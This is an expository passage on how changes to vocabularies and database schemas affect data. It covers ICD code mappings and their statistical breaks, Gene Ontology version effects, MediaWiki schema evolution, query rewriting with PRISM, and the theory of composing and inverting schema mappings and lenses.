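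The kind of match matters even more when a program follows several mappings in a row. Two exact matches give an exact match, and two broad ones give a broad match. But a broad match followed by a narrow one can lead from "Red Delicious" to "apple" to "Granny Smith". Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, describe a real case from O×O, a service that follows cross-references between biomedical vocabularies. They started from "free limb" in an ontology of human anatomy. One step led to "limb" in Uberon, an anatomy ontology for many species. Two steps led to seven more terms, including an obsolete one and "extremities", which usually means hands and feet. O×O treated all cross-references alike, so users had no warning that "extremities" was only a related match.

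SSSOM, the standard that Matentzoglu and colleagues propose, requires each mapping to record the two terms, the kind of match and the method used to find it. In version 0.9 the method could be a comparison of names, a reasoner's inference, an expert's judgement, a similarity score or a mixture. The fields for the author, the reviewer, the date, a confidence score and the versions of both vocabularies are optional, so a mapping file can meet the standard without identifying who made it or how sure they were. The designers also want people to record the matches they rejected, because otherwise a missing pair could mean either that an expert turned it down or that nobody considered it.

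Even a complete record can contain a doubtful judgement. To illustrate the author field, Matentzoglu and colleagues imagine an expert who declares Uberon's "limb" an exact match for the human "free limb". Elsewhere they use a bare pairing of the two ontologies' limb terms to show how a mapping can hide a difference in species. Someone could treat the terms as equivalent if they studied only human patients, but not if they also had data on mice.

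### From ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM and back

In October 2015 the United States switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, the American versions of the ninth and tenth revisions of the International Classification of Diseases. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) counts 14,567 diagnosis codes in ICD-9-CM in 2015 and 71,486 in ICD-10-CM in 2017.

Two federal agencies published the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs) to help people move between the two. A forward file lists possible new codes for each old one, and a backward file lists possible old codes for each new one. A row looks like this:

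`90241 S35403A 10000`

The first code is the source and the second is the target. In the last group, the first digit is 1 if the match is only approximate, the second is 1 if the source code has no acceptable translation, and the third is 1 if expressing the source code takes several target codes together. The last two digits organise those combinations.

The US health department's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* counts two codes as equivalent only if they cover the same conditions, whatever their titles. ICD-9-CM and its replacement, ICD-10-CM, both have a catch-all code called "other specified bacterial diseases". The ICD-10-CM code includes rhinoscleroma, an infection of the nose, but ICD-9-CM has a separate code for that disease, so the match is approximate.

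The two files are not inverses of each other. Let F(a) be the set of new codes that the forward file lists for an old code a, and let G(b) be the set of old codes that the backward file lists for a new code b. A round trip from a then gives

R(a) = the union of G(b) for all b in F(a).

If the files were inverses, R(a) would contain only a. This does happen with obstruction of the bile duct. Its old code, 576.2, maps only to K83.1, which maps only back to 576.2.

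Now take a woman who had eclampsia, a dangerous condition in which high blood pressure in or after pregnancy leads to seizures. She gave birth during her hospital stay and had the complication afterwards. Her old code is 642.62, "eclampsia, delivered, with mention of postpartum complication". The forward file gives a single new code, O15.2, "eclampsia in the puerperium", the weeks after birth. The backward file offers four old codes for O15.2:

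- **642.44:** mild or unspecified pre-eclampsia, after the birth
- **642.64:** eclampsia, after the birth
- **642.72:** pre-eclampsia or eclampsia on top of existing high blood pressure, delivered during the stay, with a complication afterwards
- **642.74:** the same, but as a condition after the birth

The original code isn't among them, so any code an analyst chooses changes the record. Code 642.44 removes the eclampsia diagnosis. Code 642.64 keeps the diagnosis but omits the fact that the patient gave birth during that stay. Either of the others adds a history of high blood pressure.

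The main cause is that the two classifications divide pregnancy differently. ICD-9-CM records whether the patient gave birth during the episode of care, while ICD-10-CM records the trimester, or whether the problem arose in labour or after the birth. Neither determines the other. HHS could have linked every old code for a condition to every new one, but adopted rules to keep the lists short. Those rules would put 642.62 on the list for O15.2, so its absence may be a mistake. Adding it would make the original code one of five options, and an analyst with only the new code still couldn't tell which was right.

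Mapping from the more detailed vocabulary to the less detailed one and back also loses information. The new code for a laceration of the right renal artery maps to the old "injury to renal artery", which maps forward to "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery". The record still shows an injured renal artery, but no longer shows which one or that the injury was a laceration.

ICD-10-CM is less detailed than its predecessor in some places. The National Center for Health Statistics user's guide *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) lists seven old codes for primary tuberculous infection, which differ in whether and how a laboratory confirmed it. The designers of ICD-10-CM deliberately dropped that detail and left one code for primary respiratory tuberculosis.

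#### Choosing one code from several

NCHS warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks". They list plausible translations, and users have to choose among them for their own purposes. Someone with a few old records and the doctors' notes can code the records again from the notes, but an analyst with millions of codes and no notes needs a general rule, and applying it may require inventing details.

One ICD-9-CM code covers the traumatic amputation of both feet, whether complete or partial. ICD-10-CM has a separate code for each foot and each degree, so there are four possible pairs. NCHS suggests that an analyst could always use the codes for partial amputation. This rule is consistent and easy to document, but patients who lost both feet entirely would appear in the converted data as having lost only part of each.

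People also make mistakes when they choose between codes. For toxic encephalopathy (damage to the brain by a poison), the NCHS guide lists three old codes and suggests 323.72 for research on toxic encephalitis. In the guide's own list, 323.72 is toxic myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The code for encephalitis is 323.71.

### Counting imperfect matches

Ellis and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of ICD-9-CM codes map one-to-one to ICD-10-CM. But the table in *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* lists exactly one ICD-10-CM target for 10,741 of 16,038 ICD-9-CM entries, or 67%.

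The two figures can both be right because a code can have a single listed target without being equivalent to it. For example, "Injury to renal artery" has one target, but several new codes map back to the old one, and the GEMs mark the match as approximate. Treating 67% as the share of codes that keep their exact meaning would greatly underestimate the loss.

Boyd and colleagues looked at the pattern of links around each code. As *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system* explains, they treated the GEMs as a network in which the codes are points and the mappings are arrows between them. According to *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification*, a later study of internal medicine, the method first sorts codes into 28 patterns and then groups these into five categories:

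- **Identity:** the old and new codes are equivalent.
- **Class to subclass:** one old code corresponds to several new ones.
- **Subclass to class:** several old codes correspond to one new one.
- **No transition:** the old code has no counterpart.
- **Convoluted:** several codes on both sides are linked in a tangle, and some of the links run in only one direction.

The eclampsia codes show how mappings become tangled. Code 642.62 maps to O15.2, but O15.2 maps to four other codes, two of which concern existing high blood pressure and have further mappings of their own.

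Boyd and colleagues applied the method to 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois Medicaid, a public insurance programme, in 2010. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* reports that 36% of the code mappings were convoluted. In a second study, of procedure codes for 3,290 patients, 55% were convoluted, 40% were simple and 5% had no mapping.

Convoluted mappings are concentrated in certain specialties, so a national average is of little use to a maternity hospital. Becker's ASC Review, a trade publication, reports that their share ranges from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries, and that convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27% of emergency department costs.

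The 36% measures how complicated the mappings are, not how much meaning they lose. ICD-9-CM has one code for stress fractures of any bone without its own code. If ICD-10-CM divides that code neatly by bone, the mapping counts as class to subclass rather than convoluted, but the old code still doesn't show which bone was broken. A convoluted mapping may lose nothing important if all the candidate codes belong to the same group in the analyst's study.

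### What the switch did to disease statistics

Researchers and insurers rarely count single codes. They use groupers, programs that sort thousands of codes into a few hundred categories. The developers of each grouper had to decide where the new codes belonged. Ellis and colleagues tested three groupers on insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, covering 18 to 27 million privately insured Americans each month. The changeover was abrupt, with 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 using the new codes.

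For each category they fitted a line with a possible break at the changeover:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Dₜ(t − t₀) + a seasonal term.

Here yₜ is the share of people with a diagnosis in that category in month t, t₀ is October 2015, and Dₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₂ measures the sudden jump and β₃ any change in trend. This design is called an interrupted time series. Since the age, sex and insurance of the population hardly changed that month, a large jump almost certainly comes from the coding and not from people's health.

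None of the World Health Organization's 19 broad chapters jumped by 20% or more, but about one in six categories did in each of two US groupers. The count was 20 of 127 in the grouper that the government uses to adjust payments between health plans, and 46 of 282 in one from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency.

Among the conditions that Ellis and colleagues examined closely, heart attacks had the largest jump, rising by 131.5% in the payment grouper, from 0.88 to about 2.04 people per 10,000 a month. AHRQ's grouper showed no meaningful change for the same claims. The difference came from non-STEMI heart attacks, which lack a characteristic sign on the electrocardiogram. The payment grouper began to count them as heart attacks in 2015, while AHRQ's grouper already did. In the payment grouper, the neighbouring category of unstable angina and other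 acute heart disease fell by about 0.9 per 10,000, so most of the extra heart attacks had probably moved from there.

Diabetes shows a similar shift between categories. In the payment grouper, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4%, or about 25 people per 10,000, while diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%, or about 22 per 10,000. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate diagnoses without specifying whether they were related, and the grouper would not necessarily connect them. ICD-10-CM has a single code that links the two, and the grouper counts it as a complication.

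AHRQ's grouper was steadier for diabetes and heart attacks but not for pregnancy. Its category for other complications of birth fell by 58.8%, and the one for other complications of pregnancy rose by 66.6%. A researcher therefore has to check each category for a break, even when using the better grouper.

*A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* summarises an earlier interrupted time series that used 2012 to 2015 hospital records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The breaks at the switch to ICD-10 ranged from a fall of 8.9% for irregular heartbeats to a rise of 10.9% for psychoses. These are far smaller than the jump in heart attacks, but the patients and disease categories also differed. Even a 10% error would be serious for someone trying to tell whether a new treatment had reduced admissions.

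### From ICD-10 to ICD-11

*Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* examines 29,172 ICD-10-CM codes. Of these, 24,792 (85%) have one listed target in ICD-11, 3,453 (12%) have several and 927 (3%) have none. A single target is not necessarily an exact match.

When a code maps to several targets, sometimes all of them are needed. ICD-11 lets a coder combine codes to express a detail, which is called postcoordination. For example, the ICD-10-CM code for a less common type of diabetes with diabetic dermatitis maps to two ICD-11 codes, one for the type of diabetes and one for diabetic skin lesions. A program that kept only the first would lose the complication. A study that predicted patients' risk of death from the converted data could then count them as healthier than they were.

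Ellis and colleagues could compare only records from before the switch with records from after it. Coding the same records under both classifications is a more direct test. In *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision*, German researchers did this with 200 death certificates. They judged that ICD-11 lost some of the information in 68 different diagnosis texts, which appeared in 90 entries on 88 certificates. ICD-10 had represented only 18 of those 90 entries adequately, so most of the loss already existed under ICD-10.

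The share of codes from the chapter on circulatory diseases fell from 34% in ICD-10 to 28% in ICD-11. Part of the drop occurred because the total grew from 983 ICD-10 codes to 1,068 main ICD-11 codes, since ICD-11 allowed more than one per diagnosis. The same number of circulatory codes would have made up only 31% of the larger total. ICD-11 also moved stroke to the chapter on the nervous system, whose codes became more frequent, and this probably explains some of the rest.

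Results for whole countries are more encouraging. The review *ICD-11 and diabetes* reports that Canada checked more than 100 national health indicators and found ICD-11 equivalents for a high proportion of them. Some indicators need postcoordination to keep their detail. Others have a match in the Foundation, the large collection of entries underlying ICD-11, but not in the list of codes that countries use for reporting. The review recommends that health systems validate mappings on their own data and code records under both the old and new classifications for a period. Double coding is expensive, but it would let analysts measure the break in each statistic instead of estimating it from a trend.

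### The same genes under different versions of the Gene Ontology

With hospital records, it is hard to separate a change in the vocabulary from a change in how doctors use it. Biologists can separate the two more easily by analysing one fixed dataset with successive versions of the Gene Ontology.

The usual analysis starts with a list of genes that are unusually active or inactive in patients with some disease. A program then checks whether the genes annotated with each Gene Ontology term appear on the list more often than chance would predict. Suppose there are N genes in all, K of them annotated with the term, and n genes on the list, of which k have the annotation. The probability of an overlap at least that large by chance is

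p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k up to the smaller of K and n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If p is small enough, the term is "enriched", and the biologist takes it as a clue to what the disease does. K depends on the annotations and also on the ontology, because a gene annotated with a term counts towards all the broader terms above it.

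Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, repeated this analysis on 104 gene lists from 92 diseases with yearly versions from 2004 to 2015. They compared each set of enriched terms, A, with the set B from a reference analysis of 2015, using the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. With the annotations fixed at January 2015 and only the ontology changed, the median was 0.27 for the 2004 version. At that value, two analyses that each found 100 terms would share about 43. With the ontology fixed and only the annotations changed, the median stayed between 0.038 and 0.1 until 2010. Changes in the ontology's structure thus had a large effect on the results, but the growth in annotations had a larger one.

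Influenza is an example of how this happened. Biologists have known since 1981 that the body responds to the virus by producing interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, but the Gene Ontology had no term for "response to interferon-gamma" until March 2008. Until 2011 only 15 genes were annotated with the term, and two of those were among the 967 genes on the influenza list. If the comparison covers about 20,000 human genes, about 0.7 of the 15 would be expected on the list by chance, so two is weak evidence. In 2012 the number of annotated genes rose to 87 and the term became significant. A biologist who ran the analysis in 2010 would therefore have missed a response that had been known for almost thirty years.

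However, the index can be low even if the old results were correct. The influenza list had four enriched terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015. Even if all four had remained significant, the index could not have exceeded 4/112, or 0.04. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from new findings rather than reversals. The cancer results are more concerning, because individual terms for lung and pancreatic cancer repeatedly gained and lost significance from one year to the next.

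An earlier study by Groß, one of COnto-Diff's developers, and colleagues was more reassuring. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (2025) reports that they found the results surprisingly stable once they counted a similar term as a match for one that had disappeared. Tomczak and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement to their own study's longer period, larger collection of data and use of the latest version as the reference. Groß and colleagues used two datasets and a reference from the middle of their period, so no version was more than four years from it.

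Tomczak and colleagues also mention that the earlier study used the Dice index, D, instead of the Jaccard index, J. This explains little of the difference between the results, since D = 2J/(1 + J) and a Jaccard index of 0.27 is only 0.43 on the Dice scale. Treating similar terms as matches could matter more. If an old analysis found "immune response" and a new one found a specific kind of immune response, a biologist would see agreement, but the Jaccard index would count them as two different terms. Tomczak and colleagues chose not to adjust for similarity, so their figures overstate how much a biologist's conclusions would have changed.

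Wadi and colleagues found in 2016 that many analysis tools relied on outdated annotations. According to *GOATOOLS*, they concluded that thousands of recent studies had therefore markedly underestimated the functional significance of their gene lists. They also counted 14,735 human biological processes in 2016, up from 6,509 in 2009, so a study that used the 2009 version could not have detected any process added since.

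Tomczak and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their gene lists along with the exact versions of the Gene Ontology and annotations they used. Other biologists can then repeat the analysis whenever a new version appears, because the gene lists don't depend on the ontology. Hospitals can likewise recode patient records in a new vocabulary only if they keep the doctors' notes.

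## How do databases change structure and keep old queries working?

Developers who restructure a database usually know exactly where each stored value went, because their own script moved it. Nobody knows this for ICD codes, because the old and new categories divide patients differently. If somebody has recorded the database changes in a form that a program can read, the program can translate many old queries exactly. In practice, developers have mostly repaired queries by hand, and the history of Wikipedia's database gives an idea of how much repair is needed.

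### Wikipedia's database from 2003 to 2007

MediaWiki is the free software behind Wikipedia, and by 2008 more than 30,000 wikis used it. It builds web pages from the results of database queries. *Schema Evolution in Wikipedia* (Curino, Moon and colleagues, 2008) examines the 171 versions of the database's schema released between April 2003 and November 2007. In that time the schema grew from 17 tables to 34 and from 100 columns to 242. Developers were adding features, as well as tables to cache results for speed and to preserve deleted or outdated content.

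Only 94 of the steps between versions, about 55%, changed the tables and columns themselves. In 69 steps, developers changed keys or indexes, the structures that speed up searches. Changing an index can make a query slower but doesn't break it, because the query doesn't specify how to find the data. In 15 steps, developers went back to an earlier version.

To classify the structural changes, Curino and colleagues used schema modification operators, the named, reusable steps that also specify what happens to the stored data. MediaWiki's history comes to 269 uses of them:

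| Operator | What it does | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| ADD COLUMN | Adds a column and fills it from a constant or a function | 104 |
| DROP COLUMN | Removes a column | 71 |
| RENAME COLUMN | Changes a column's name | 43 |
| CREATE TABLE | Adds an empty table | 24 |
| DROP TABLE | Removes a table | 9 |
| COPY TABLE | Duplicates a table | 6 |
| MERGE TABLE | Puts the rows of two tables with the same columns into one | 4 |
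| COPY COLUMN | Copies a column into another table, matching rows by a stated condition | 4 |
| RENAME TABLE | Changes a table's name | 3 |
| MOVE COLUMN | Does the same as COPY COLUMN, then drops the original | 1 |
| DISTRIBUTE TABLE | Divides a table's rows between two new tables | 0 |

Adding and dropping single columns gave a net gain of only 33, so most of the other 109 extra columns must have come with new tables.

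The changes were also uneven. The step from version 41 to version 42 took 92 of the 269 operations, while the next largest step that Curino and colleagues list took 12. Before version 42, MediaWiki kept the current text of every article in one table and all earlier texts in another. In version 42, the developers replaced these with separate tables for pages, revisions and text.

### How many old queries still ran

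Curino and colleagues then took queries written for one version of the schema and ran them on the others. They counted both individual queries and templates. A template is a query without its particular values, so searches for the articles on Paris and Amsterdam share one template.

They used three sets of queries written for the newest schema, version 171, and ran them on all the earlier ones:

- the 500 most common templates on Wikipedia itself, taken from more than 780 million queries
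- 2,496 queries that they produced by using every feature they could reach in their own copy of MediaWiki
- the 148 templates behind those queries

The share of queries that ran successfully fell in steps as the versions got older, with a drop of about 30% between versions 42 and 41. The Wikipedia and laboratory templates gave very similar results, which suggests that the laboratory queries were realistic.

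The other three sets were written for version 28, which belonged to a release from August 2004. Curino and colleagues ran these on every later version:

| Queries written for version 28 | Number | Share that still ran on version 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from their own copy of the old release | 4,175 | 2.9% |
| Templates behind those queries | 74 | About 22% |
| Test queries that each read a single column | 133 | At least 68% |

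Developers had removed or renamed at most a third of the old columns, yet more than three-quarters of the query templates failed. A query fails if even one of its columns is missing, and the developers had changed the parts of the schema that the software used most. The step from version 41 to version 42 alone broke over 70% of the templates. The success rate for individual queries was even lower because MediaWiki used the failed templates most often.

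Wikipedia kept working because its developers revised the scripts along with the schema. The failures show how much they had to rewrite, and what would have happened to an outside program written in 2004 and never updated. The figures may also understate the problem, since the test counted a query as successful if it ran, even if its answer was wrong. That could happen if a column kept its name but developers had begun to store something else in it.

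### Most schemas hardly change

MediaWiki's schema changed unusually fast. Its number of tables grew by about 22% a year once the software was in use, compared with 16% for a health management system that an earlier study had followed. Researchers had also tended to choose databases with plenty of change to study. Vassiliadis (2021), in *Profiles of Schema Evolution in Free Open Source Software Projects*, instead collected every suitable schema he could find on GitHub, leaving out tests, demonstrations and projects with a single contributor. The 327 schemas included:

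- 132 (40%) that had only ever had one version
- 34 (10%) with several versions but no change to any table, column, data type or primary key
- 65 (20%) that were almost frozen, with at most three structural revisions affecting ten columns or fewer
- 22 (7%) in the most active group, where the median schema had 254 column changes

Of the 34 projects that had several versions but no structural change, 68% lasted more than two years, so most of the frozen schemas did not belong to short-lived projects.

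When schemas do change, they tend to change early. In *Time-Related Patterns Of Schema Evolution*, Vassiliadis and Karakasidis (2025) looked at 151 of these projects that had lasted over a year and had more than one schema version. In about two-thirds, nearly all the change happened around a single point, usually soon after the schema first appeared. A quarter changed in regular steps, and the remaining 11% changed late. These proportions depend partly on the measure, which counts the columns in the original design as change. A large schema that its developers later revise a little will therefore appear to have changed almost entirely at the start.

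Even MediaWiki's schema grew more slowly over time. *Schema Evolution and Gravitation to Rigidity* (Vassiliadis) covers a longer history of the same schema, which had 50 tables and 318 columns after almost nine years. It had gained 142 columns by November 2007, but only 76 more in the following four years or so.

Vassiliadis left out projects that store their schema as a series of change scripts, because his program needed the whole schema in one file. Teams that expect frequent changes often use such scripts, so the true share of frozen schemas may be lower. He also warns against applying the results to companies' private databases.

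Vassiliadis suspects that schemas stay the same because people are afraid to change them, rather than because they don't need to. He cites a survey of 20 database administrators at three large companies around Boston, who tried very hard to avoid changing a schema even when the business had changed. The histories on GitHub can't show which explanation is right, since they record only the changes that people made.

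Leaving a schema unchanged can make queries inefficient, though. *Impact Study of NoSQL Refactoring in SkyServer Database* (Gallinucci, Golfarelli and colleagues, 2025) used query logs to study a public astronomy database at three points between 2003 and 2023. It compared designs that store the data for a query together. Moving the data to a better design took days but reduced the work of running queries by an order of magnitude.

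Let c₁ and c₂ be the cost of an average query before and after a migration, m the cost of moving the data, and r the cost of repairing the programs that use them. The migration pays for itself after n queries if

n(c₁ − c₂) > m + r.

Gallinucci and colleagues measured the other costs but left out r. For MediaWiki, r would have been large because one step broke most of the query templates. Gallinucci and colleagues propose a tool that would advise administrators on whether and when to migrate. A tool that repaired old queries automatically would instead reduce r.

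### How PRISM rewrites a query

Carlo Curino, Hyun Moon and Carlo Zaniolo built such a tool, PRISM, in 2008. An administrator describes a planned change as a sequence of schema modification operators. Before any data moves, PRISM checks whether the change would lose information or store the same information twice. It can then generate the script that moves the data, and translate old queries to fit the new schema. Curino and colleagues report testing it on MediaWiki's history.

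Suppose Amsterdam has a table `bridges(id, name, canal, height)`, where `id` identifies each bridge and `height` is the clearance above the water in metres. The city's surveyors want to maintain the clearances separately, so the administrator moves that column to a new table:

1. COPY TABLE `bridges` into `clearances`.
2. DROP COLUMN `name` and DROP COLUMN `canal` from `clearances`.
3. DROP COLUMN `height` from `bridges`.

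The database now has the tables `bridges(id, name, canal)` and `clearances(id, height)`. A program that plans boat trips still sends its old query for low bridges:

`SELECT name FROM bridges WHERE height < 2.5`

This fails because `bridges` no longer has a height column. But the operators determine how the old and new tables are related. Write B for the old table of bridges, B′ for the new one and C for the table of clearances. Then

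B(i, n, c, h) → B′(i, n, c) ∧ C(i, h)

B′(i, n, c) ∧ C(i, h) → B(i, n, c, h).

According to the upper rule, every old row survives in two pieces. According to the lower one, joining two pieces with the same `id` always gives back a row that existed before. This holds because no two bridges share an `id`. A program can therefore replace the old table in the query with the two new ones, joined on `id`:

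`SELECT b.name FROM bridges b JOIN clearances c ON b.id = c.id WHERE c.height < 2.5`

If the Torensluis is bridge 7 and has a clearance of 2.3 metres, the database finds bridge 7 in `clearances`, looks up its name in `bridges` and returns "Torensluis", the same result as before the change.

The rewritten query stays correct only under certain conditions. If the surveyors begin to keep several measurements for each bridge, the query may list the same bridge twice. The administrator can prevent this with a constraint that allows one clearance per bridge. Careless rewriting can also break a query that already worked. A request for the names of all bridges runs unchanged on the new table, but if a program rebuilt the whole old table first, the answer would leave out any new bridge that nobody had measured yet.

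A log that lists each step separately makes the change look as if it lost data, as happens when an editor moves a slot in an ontology. Some of the 71 columns dropped in MediaWiki's history may also have had copies elsewhere.

This kind of rewriting lets an old program read the data. If the program also changes the data, someone has to specify how those changes reach the new tables. Bidirectional operators and lenses are ways to do this.

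### Combining many steps into one

A query written for version 28 of MediaWiki's database schema has to pass through 143 translation steps to reach version 171. Combining these steps into a single translation sometimes requires a more powerful rule language than the separate steps did.

Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, in *Composing Schema Mappings*, define a schema mapping as a source schema, a target schema and a set of rules that relate them. A typical rule has the form

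∀x (φ(x) → ∃y ψ(x, y)),

where φ describes rows in the source and ψ describes rows that must then exist in the target. The y stands for values that the rule requires but doesn't specify, such as a new identification number. One source database can therefore have many permissible targets. To compose two mappings is to find rules that link the starting schema directly to the final one. A starting database I₁ and a final database I₃ must satisfy the combined rules exactly when there is some intermediate database I₂ that would connect them.

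In Fagin and colleagues' example, a university begins with a table Takes, which lists students' names and courses. The intermediate version copies this table and gives each student an ID:

Takes(n, c) → Takes₁(n, c)

Takes(n, c) → ∃s Student(n, s)

The final version records each course under the student's ID instead of the name:

Student(n, s) ∧ Takes₁(n, c) → Enrollment(s, c)

Alice takes Math and Art, and her ID is 1234, so the final table contains (1234, Math) and (1234, Art). The obvious way to skip the intermediate version is the rule

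Takes(n, c) → ∃s Enrollment(s, c).

However, a table with Math under 1234 and Art under 5678 also satisfies this rule. Alice's two courses would then appear to belong to two students.

A rule that covers two courses at a time would fix Alice's record, but not the record of a student with three courses. Fagin and colleagues proved that no finite set of such rules is enough. In any finite set, there is a maximum number of rows, ℓ, that a single rule requires at once. A program that fills the final table by applying the rules can use each ID it invents in at most ℓ rows, so the rules don't guarantee a single ID for a student who takes ℓ + 1 courses.

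The solution is to let a rule refer to a function:

∃f ∀n ∀c (Takes(n, c) → Enrollment(f(n), c)).

The function f assigns an ID to each name. The ID depends only on the name, so all of Alice's courses get the same one. Logicians call this a second-order rule because it asserts that a function exists, not just a single value. Fagin and colleagues showed that rules of this kind can express the composition of any finite chain of mappings that use the simpler rules.

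Checking whether two given databases satisfy a second-order rule can be NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings* (Arenas, Pérez and colleagues, 2009) explains that this rules out ordinary first-order logic as a general language for composition. Checking a fixed first-order formula is always fast, so such a formula could not express the hardest cases.

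Even second-order rules cannot in general express the composition of mappings when the target schema has constraints of its own, such as a requirement that no two students share an ID. *Composition with Target Constraints*, by Arenas, Fagin and Nash, proves this and introduces a more expressive kind of rule. This limit matters in practice because most real schemas have some constraints.

Many migrations avoid the problem because none of their steps invents a value. They may only rename, copy, merge or drop columns or tables, for example. Composing such steps needs only simple rules, however long the chain. An administrator should take more care with a step that creates new identifiers, because later steps may depend on every row getting the right one.

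### Why most mappings have no exact inverse

Migration tools also need to run mappings backwards. Suppose a city exchanges data with a shipping authority through a mapping from its own schema, A, to the authority's schema, B. The city then replaces A with A′. Arenas and colleagues point out that the city doesn't have to write a new mapping from A′ to B if it can invert the step from A to A′ and compose the result with the old mapping. Rewriting the query about low bridges also relied on an inverse, since the program needed a way to rebuild the old table from the new ones.

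That inverse existed because the administrator had moved the heights. Suppose she had simply deleted them. With the other columns left out for brevity, the mapping would be

Bridges(n, h) → Names(n).

The new table contains only "Torensluis", whether the bridge has a clearance of 2.3 metres or 4 metres. Two different old databases therefore produce the same new one, and no rule can recover the clearance from the new one alone.

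Fagin (2006), in *Inverting Schema Mappings*, defined an inverse by what happens on a round trip: composing a mapping with its inverse should have the same effect as copying every row. For mappings made of simple rules, there is an exact test of whether an inverse exists. Let Sol(I) be the set of all target databases that the mapping permits for a source I. The mapping has an inverse if and only if, for all sources I₁ and I₂,

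Sol(I₂) ⊆ Sol(I₁) implies I₁ ⊆ I₂.

The two versions of the Torensluis fail this test. They permit exactly the same targets, but neither contains the other's row.

A mapping can lose information even if it keeps every value. *The Inverse*, a set of slides by Pérez, includes a mapping that splits a table of pairs into two separate lists. If an administrator did this to a table of bridge names and the canals they cross, every name and canal would survive, but nobody could tell which bridge crosses which canal. The table of clearances avoided this problem because both new tables kept the `id`. Merging tables causes a different problem, since reversing a union requires an "or", as Libkin notes in *Data Integration and Exchange*. After someone merges a table of canals and a table of rivers into a table of waterways, the reverse rule can only establish that each waterway was a canal or a river.

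Since exact inverses are rare, Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues (2007), in *Quasi-inverses of schema mappings*, introduced a weaker kind. A quasi-inverse doesn't have to distinguish between old databases that permit the same targets. For the deleted heights, it would be

Names(n) → ∃h Bridges(n, h).

This restores every bridge and records that it had some height, with a null (a marker for an unknown value) in place of the number. Deleting the column again would give the administrator the same list of names. Researchers have since proposed another notion of inverse, the maximum recovery, which exists for every mapping made of simple rules. But Arenas, Pérez and colleagues caution in *Query Language based Inverses of Schema Mappings* that most of these inverses need logical features that are difficult to use in practice.

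With the quasi-inverse, a program can run old queries on the restored table, but it has to decide what to do about the nulls. The standard approach is to return only certain answers, those that are correct whatever the missing values may be. If q is the query and J ranges over all the databases that the rules permit, the certain answers are

⋂ q(J).

A query for the names of all bridges returns a complete answer. A query for bridges lower than 2.5 metres returns an empty list, because any of them might be higher. The list is correct as a list of bridges that are certainly low, but the program that plans boat trips would treat the empty list as proof that there are no low bridges, and could send a tall boat towards the Torensluis. It would be safer here for the query to fail with an error.

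To keep the query useful, the administrator has to save the heights before deleting the column. PRIMA, a companion to PRISM by Curino, Moon, Zaniolo and others, keeps a database's past contents and lets people query them across schema versions. A saved height is only the last one recorded, and it will be wrong if the city has since rebuilt the bridge.

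## Can old and new versions be used at the same time?

PRISM lets an old program read a database after its structure has changed. But during a changeover, old programs usually need to write to the database too. Suppose half of Amsterdam's bridge inspectors have a new version of an app and the rest still have the old one. Each group should see the other's edits. Developers can arrange this by translating edits in both directions while both versions are in use. If they can make everyone upgrade within a known time, they can instead divide the change into small steps, each safe for anyone one step behind.

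### Lenses

A lens is a pair of functions that translate in opposite directions. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, designed a programming language for lenses, partly to synchronise data such as the bookmarks of different web browsers. Let C be the set of possible states of the full data, and A the set of possible states of a simplified version. The functions are

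get: C → A

put: A × C → C.

The get function extracts the simplified version of the data. After somebody edits that version, the put function merges the result into the full data. Put needs the original data as well as the edited version, because get usually leaves some of the data out.

A lens is well behaved if it obeys two round-trip laws:

put(get(c), c) = c (GetPut)

get(put(a, c)) = a (PutGet)

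GetPut means that if nobody edits the simplified version, the full data stay the same. PutGet means that if somebody does edit it, the edit will be there the next time they look.

Suppose the city has this table, and the old app shows only the names:

| name | clearance |
|---|---|
| Torensluis | 2.3 |
| Magerebrug | 3.1 |

An inspector corrects "Magerebrug" to "Magere Brug". A sensible put function changes the second name and keeps 3.1 beside it. Reading the table again gives the corrected list, so PutGet holds. If the inspector had saved the list without editing it, the table would have stayed the same, so GetPut holds too.

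Two examples adapted from Foster and colleagues each break one law. In the first, put stores the new names correctly but sets every clearance to 0. PutGet still holds, but GetPut fails, because an inspector who opens the list and saves it unedited wipes out the measurements. In the second, the stored table has only names, and a new version of the app adds a clearance that get always reports as 0. If an inspector enters 2.3 for the Torensluis, put has nowhere to store the number, and the app shows 0 again. This breaks PutGet, and it will happen whenever a new version has a column that the old tables have no place for.

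A lens can obey both laws and still produce false data. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, an address book holds phone numbers and web addresses, and somebody adds a friend called Jo to a simplified list that has only the phone numbers. The put function has to supply a web address for Jo, so it fills in Google's home page. Deletions cause trouble too. If an inspector deletes the Magere Brug, saves the list and then adds the bridge again, its clearance may be gone. A third law would prevent this by requiring that a later edit completely replace an earlier one:

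put(a′, put(a, c)) = put(a′, c) (PutPut).

Foster and colleagues make this law optional because several of their most useful lenses break it.

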